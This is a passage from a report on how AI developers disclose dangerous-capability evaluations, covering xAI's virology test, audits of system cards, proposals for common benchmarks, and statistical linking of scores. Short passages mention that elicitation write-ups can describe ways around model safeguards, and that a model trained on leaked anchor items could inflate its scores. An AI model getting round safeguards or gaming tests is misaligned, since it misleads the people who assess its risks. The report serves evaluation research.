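| Detail | What xAI discloses | Enough for the virology test? |
|---|---|---|
| Item count | Nothing for any biology test | No |
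| Format | Multiple choice or open-ended for the other four tests, but nothing for the virology test | No |
| Departures from the standard method | Nothing | No |
| Model version | The final released version, without production safeguards | Yes |
| Elicitation | "High" reasoning effort; tools on for BixBench; no prompts or token limits | No |
| Number of runs | Nothing | No |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | No |
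| Human baseline | None; only Grok 4.5's score for comparison | No |

Only the model version is clear in xAI's later card. OpenAI did better in its GPT-5.6 card, giving the virology test's item count, format and expert score, but not the number of attempts. xAI had included the experts' average in its Grok 4 card but left it out of the later one.

The scores suggest that the missing item count may be 322, the size of SecureBio's original release. Out of 322 questions, 217 correct answers would give Grok 4.6's 67.4%, and 211 would give Grok 4.5's 65.5%. With one attempt per question, the two scores would not both fit OpenAI's 350 questions, the 279 in the revised version, or the text-only part of either release. This is weak evidence, since two arbitrary percentages would both fit 322 about 10% of the time, and averages over several attempts could fit any of the sets. If the count is 322,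 Grok 4.6 answered only six more questions correctly than Grok 4.5, which could easily be chance. The answer format would still be unknown.

The statement about safeguards is also unclear. xAI says it ran the biology benchmarks without production safeguards unless it states otherwise. One of the section's in-house tests, BioUseBench, measures refusals, and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the test's most severe questions. xAI doesn't state an exception for this test, so either it left one out or the model refuses most such questions even without production safeguards. If the model does refuse them without those safeguards, refusals may have lowered the virology score too, although the virology questions are probably much milder.

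### Information hazards

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details. A full example question could contain dangerous knowledge, and a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. Ho and Berg accept this reason but think it is "unlikely to be the full story" because cards also omit harmless information, such as the range of possible scores.

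Their argument is convincing for most of the eight details. Knowing that a test has 350 questions, or that a developer ran it five times, doesn't help anyone grow a virus. McCaslin and colleagues also consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with companies' testing, and changed or removed criteria they considered sensitive. Elicitation is the main exception, because a full description can include ways around safeguards.

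What outside testers publish supports this view. SecureBio disclosed that it tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters off. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI gives no confidence intervals even for its coding and legal tests, where they could not help anyone make a weapon. The biology section probably lacks them for the same reason.

There are more ordinary explanations. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write cards on tight commercial schedules, and Reed and colleagues suggest that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. Ho and Berg raise the less innocent possibility that a company can avoid extra safety work by testing or reporting too little. The audits can't show which of these explanations applies to a given card, but lack of time would be enough to explain a missing item count.

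McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show truly hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the card that it has checked them. A card with this confirmation loses no points. SecureBio already follows published principles for its assessments, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It also sometimes publishes its own reports independently of the developers.

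Independent confirmation would make a single score more trustworthy, but it would help less with comparing scores across companies. If one institute confirms that OpenAI elicited its model's capabilities well and another confirms the same for xAI, readers still don't know whether the two companies used similar prompts and tools. One body would have to see the prompts and tools from both companies and say whether they match.

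### Good reporting of poor tests

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a card can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to see the flaws.

Some flaws don't show up in a card, such as the marking errors in Anthropic's Cybench results or the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified. A card can also leave out careful work. For example, xAI may have run its virology test very carefully but not described how.

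Full disclosure doesn't make two scores comparable. If one company reports using single-select questions and another reports using multiple-response questions, both get credit for disclosing the format, and readers learn that the scores can't be compared.

Auditors who work only from documents also have to rely on the developer's account of what it did. Ho and Berg suggest that tests by outsiders, such as SecureBio or the UK AI Security Institute, may deserve more trust because companies have an incentive to underreport. But outsiders test models less often than developers do, and in two of the cases Ho and Berg looked at, the outsiders did not disclose which models they had tested.

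## Proposals for a common benchmark suite

STREAM leaves developers free to choose their tests and how to run them, so a card can meet every STREAM criterion and still report a score that readers can't compare with any other company's. Other proposals would standardise the procedure, the test items or the scale for comparing results. Most are drafts or voluntary guidance, and none commits the major developers to running the same dangerous-capability tests in the same way.

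### What each proposal would standardise

Some proposals cover only how evaluations are reported. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues presented Evaluation Cards as a working public tool. It files each score under a family of benchmarks, any composite it belongs to, the benchmark, the split (such as a subset) and the metric. A ProtocolQA score would therefore have a different entry from xAI's pooled score, although both are labelled LAB-Bench. But the tool depends on what others publish, and the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields. The academic paper *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) proposes a common way to describe evaluations, but two developers could use it and still run their tests completely differently.

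The main procedural proposals come from governments. CAISI's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST released it on 30 January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and describes adoption as voluntary.

CAISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes whose ten members include the UK, Japan and the EU. In February the network published a list of practices its members broadly agreed on, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July it published a fuller guide for outside testers. The guide does not cover tests of AI agents such as Cybench, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, although many of its recommendations would apply to them. It still links to NIST's January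 draft, so NIST had probably not published a final version by July.

Members of the network have also tested models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK that aimed to develop a common approach to testing in different languages. In the next exercise, three members (the EU's AI Office, the UK and Australia) tested AI agents' hacking abilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They ran two open models, partly to find out which test conditions affect the results.

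Another part of that exercise showed that marking is hard to standardise. AISI reports that AI judges disagreed with people in roughly 23 to 28% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely, and that the AI judges were usually more lenient. If every disagreement went the same way, a score would shift by more than 20 percentage points.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the network's guide. Roughly, a result should be sound under the test conditions, carry over to real use and come out the same when someone repeats the test. Two companies could meet all three requirements with different benchmarks.

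Developers have made less progress through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* includes standardised evaluation protocols among its aims. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists LAB-Bench, WMDP and SWE-bench as commonly used benchmarks, but only to describe current practice, and concedes that developers may implement and score benchmarks inconsistently. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation defines benchmark tests as ones whose results people can compare "at scale, over time, and across models and systems", but many of the scores in system cards cannot be compared in this way.

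NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) is the closest to a common set of test items with a neutral host. In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) promises common data, metrics and scoring, and says it will hide the test data from the developers who volunteer their models. But NIST says the first three tasks are all image analysis, so AITE does not yet cover dangerous capabilities.

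NIST has also proposed a draft framework, NIST AI 200-2, that helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST set 6 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

The remaining proposals let developers keep their different tests and use statistics to compare the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) adapts the method to hacking. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of individual test items.

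| What it would standardise | Proposal | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | STREAM | 2025 | Published; outside researchers have audited cards with it |
| Reporting | Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues | June 2026 | Working public tool |
| Procedure | EU code of practice | 2025 | Adopted; applies to companies that sign |
| Procedure | AI 800-2, NIST | January 2026 | Draft |
| Procedure | Guide for outside testers, international network | July 2026 | Published; voluntary |
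| Procedure | Common protocols, Frontier Model Forum | Undated | Stated aim |
| Items | AITE, NIST | July 2026 | Started; voluntary; image analysis first |
| Method for building custom tests | AI 200-2, NIST | August 2026 | Draft |
| Scale | AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues | February 2026 | Published method |
| Scale | General capabilities index, Ho and colleagues | 2025 | Epoch AI publishes an index based on it |
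| Scale | Cyber index, Epoch AI | June 2026 | Published analysis |

### How to compare models that took different tests

Item response theory is a statistical method for comparing people, or models, that answered different questions. It gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

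A model has a 50% chance of success on an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. Under this formula, if one model's odds are three times another's on one item, they are three times the other's on every item.

Suppose two companies each run their own hacking test plus a shared set of items. For simplicity, assume all the items within each set are equally hard.

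| Items | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| First company's own | 75% | Not run; estimate 90% |
| Shared | 50% | 75% |
| Second company's own | Not run; estimate 25% | 50% |

Model N is better than Model M, but a reader who saw only the companies' own tests would conclude the opposite, because Model M scored 75% on its company's test and Model N scored 50% on a harder one. On the shared items, Model N's odds are 3 and Model M's are 1. Model N's odds on the first company's items should therefore be three times Model M's 3, which is 9, or 90%. Model M's odds on the second company's items should be a third of Model N's 1, which is 1/3, or 25%.

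Only the shared items make it possible to compare the two models. Without them, the results would fit equally well if Model N were much worse and its test much easier. Adding more private items would not help, because their difficulty would also be unknown. The number of shared items therefore limits the precision of the comparison. With 40 shared items, scores of 50% and 75% differ just enough to show that Model N is better, but with 12 the difference could easily be due to chance.

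The companies must also run the shared items in the same way. If two equally good models each had a 50% chance of solving an item per attempt, but the second company gave its model two attempts and counted one success as a solve, the first model would score 50% and the second 75%. The estimates for the items each model had not been run on would then be wrong too.

A full analysis estimates each item's difficulty separately, so it needs item-level results. Zhang and colleagues' public results for eight older models on Cybench are suitable, but they also show a limit of the method. None of the eight models earned any credit on a reverse-engineering task called SOP, so the results show that it was hard for all of them but not how hard. Similarly, if every model passes a test, the results don't show how easy it was. Linking can't recover differences between models that score the same on every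 item.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks, so they don't need item-level results. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

They set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which fixes the zero point and unit of the scale. They excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the benchmarks are linked through models tested on several of them. That left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

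A single capability number hides differences between kinds of skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on coding. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors, but the code is public, so others can check the calculations.

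A narrower index reduces this problem. For its cyber index, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sources of results, including Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The sources count attempts in different ways:

| Benchmark | Count | Epoch AI's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Pass@1 | Unguided scores from the public leaderboard |
| CyberGym | Pass@1 | Maximum of 95%, because some task descriptions are too vague |
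| ExploitGym | Pass@1 | Maximum of 65%, because many of the flaws probably can't be exploited as required |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, on flaws in smart contracts | Pass@8 | Share of contracts exploited |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises | Pass@12 | Separate results for the original and revised set-ups |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | Pass@16 | Combined success rates from system cards |

Mixing pass@1 and pass@12 across benchmarks is less of a problem than it looks, because if every model gets twelve attempts on a benchmark, the formula rates that benchmark as easier. The serious errors occur when models are tested differently on the same benchmark, because the formula then counts the effect as a difference between the models. Epoch AI's Cybench data may have this problem, since the leaderboard apparently includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic ran on only 35 of the 40 tasks.

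Adjusting for faulty items can also change scores a lot. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, so if the maximum score is 65%, about 584 of them can be exploited. A model that exploits 292 would have a raw score of 32.5% but an adjusted score of 50%. The 65% is based on a private estimate from the benchmark's makers, but Epoch AI reports that its conclusions would be much the same with any maximum of at least 50%.

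Epoch AI also had to update Claude Opus 4.6's CyberGym score to 74%. Anthropic had published a score of 67%, alongside 83% for Mythos Preview.

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete cyberattacks, is the best example of comparable procedures. Epoch AI collected results from several developers' documents and confirmed with Irregular that they were comparable. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero, so the test can't rank those two. Confirmation from a benchmark's outside maker is much stronger evidence of comparability than a shared benchmark name, though Irregular works for some of the developers.

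Epoch AI concluded that the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Earlier comparisons had shown the two models almost level, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several tests were nearly saturated. New, harder tests made the gap visible. However, the index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws, and Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering them.

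### The case for a fixed suite

If every developer ran the same fixed suite, readers would not need an index to estimate how a model would do on tests it wasn't given. Publishing the results for each item would also let readers make paired comparisons, which can detect smaller differences between models than comparisons of overall scores.

A fixed suite could also save money. If five companies each test their own model and four rivals' models, they run 25 sets of tests. A single host could test each model once, for a total of five sets. Smaller companies might save on safety testing too. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common kind of assessment in which a developer clears a model by showing that it is consistently less capable than one already judged safe. With a common suite, a company could use a rival's model as the reference and avoid expensive trials with experts. That would be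 safe only if the reference model was safe without special safeguards, or if the new model had equivalent ones.

The best reason for a fixed suite is that it limits developers' choice of which results to report. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on five independent tests. Its model has a 97% chance of leading on at least one, so the company can nearly always find a favourable result. CAISI avoided this problem when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by choosing its benchmarks in advance.

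### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a common suite is saturation, where models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Organisers can replace items regularly, but they then need to keep some "anchor items" from one version to the next to link the scores.

Suppose a 40-item test keeps 10 items as anchors and replaces the other 30. Last year's model solved 5 anchors and 15 of the old items, for a total of 50%. This year's model solves 9 anchors and 15 of the new items, for a total of 60%. The odds of solving an anchor rose from 1:1 to 9:1, although the total score rose by only ten points. If the anchors are still secret, the model must have improved a lot, and the new items must be much harder than the old ones.

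The new model could also get these results without any improvement if it had trained on the anchors. The organisers could check by running last year's model on the 30 new items. If the new items are harder, it should solve about 3. If it solves about 15, the new items are no harder than the old ones, and a leak probably explains the high score on the anchors. This check is rough with so few items, and it is possible only if the old model is still available.

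SecureBio's virology test would benefit from this kind of link, because its July 2026 revision changed the set of questions. SecureBio could make old and new scores easier to compare by stating how many questions the versions share and publishing several models' scores on both, without revealing any questions.

Another objection is that developers would train their models to do well on the suite. Hiding some items prevents models from memorising them, and FutureHouse already withholds part of LAB-Bench for this reason. But a company could still train on thousands of similar tasks, which could raise its model's score more than it improves the model's general ability. Organisers would have to change the kinds of task as well as the individual questions, which would make it harder to compare scores between versions.

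Sharing one set of items also creates more chances for a leak, which matters most when the items are hazardous. If eight organisations hold the items and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 15%, compared with 2% for a single host. But a single host that tests models through a company's servers still sends that company every question. The host would need either an agreement that the company won't keep or use the questions, or a copy of the model to run on its own computers.

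It is hard to find a host that is both neutral and capable. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that third-party assessments can add independence and expertise "in appropriate contexts". SecureBio and Irregular have the expertise but receive money from developers or the developers' association. Government institutes are more independent of the companies, and CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute already test frontier models. One of these two institutes would probably be the best host for hacking tests, perhaps using items from several makers.

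The objection about different threats is harder to answer, because developers don't agree on what they are trying to rule out. OpenAI concentrates on laboratory troubleshooting as an obstacle for novices, while Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on the work of its own staff. A single total score would require weighting these abilities, and there is no neutral way to choose the weights. Cai describes a better approach at SecureBio, which designs each test to measure one capability and combines tests into a suite for a particular threat. Developers could share the individual tests but combine them differently.

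The case for sharing individual benchmarks is stronger than the case for sharing a combined score. Even good benchmarks can't replace a company's own safety tests, because a fixed suite will miss dangers that its makers didn't anticipate. A shared suite would be most useful as a supplement to those tests, to let readers compare models.

### What a common protocol would have to fix

The failures documented for the five tests suggest a minimum set of rules:

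| What to fix | What went wrong without a rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Testers ran 35, 37 or 40 Cybench tasks, and Google DeepMind ran five of the seven RE-Bench tasks | Number each version, and list every item left out |
| Format and marking | o1 and o3 tied on the virology test in one format but not in another; OpenAI and xAI gave different instructions for open-ended ProtocolQA | Use one prompt format and one set of marking rules, and check a sample by hand |
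| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% or 100% on Cybench, depending on the count | Report pass@1 and the number of attempts; give other counts separately |
| Harness and limits | Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained almost eight points on SWE-bench Verified from a custom harness | Use the same tools, prompts and budget in one standard run |
| Model and safeguards | Different versions of Mythos Preview gave different impressions of its hacking ability | Name the exact version and state which filters were on |
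| Refusals and cheating | Some testers count refusals on biology tests as wrong and others leave them out | Report the number of each, and the score with and without them |
| Faulty items | At least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have serious flaws | Have one body remove items and rescore every model |
| Results | Two overall percentages can't show which items each model solved | Publish results by item number, keeping private questions secret |

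The first three rules would take very little effort and would have prevented the clearest failures on the two biology tests. The rule about harnesses is harder to agree on, because a standard harness can hide what a model can do. Developers could publish two results, much as ARC Prize does, with one from the standard run for comparing models and one from their best effort for ruling out danger. The best-effort run should have a stated budget too, or a company could improve its result just by spending more.

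RE-Bench would need extra rules because its tasks have no simple pass mark. Testers would have to use the same scoring function and hardware, and split the total time between attempts in the same way.

Version numbers need a strict rule about rescoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends the system common in software, in which the first number changes after a major redesign, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. Even a bug fix can make old and new scores incomparable. Anthropic's corrected marking on Cybench, for example, probably raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by several points. The host should therefore re-mark every model's saved answers even after a bug fix. Testers can do this with little effort if they keep full logs, as the network also recommends, but not if the only surviving record is a percentage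 in a system card.
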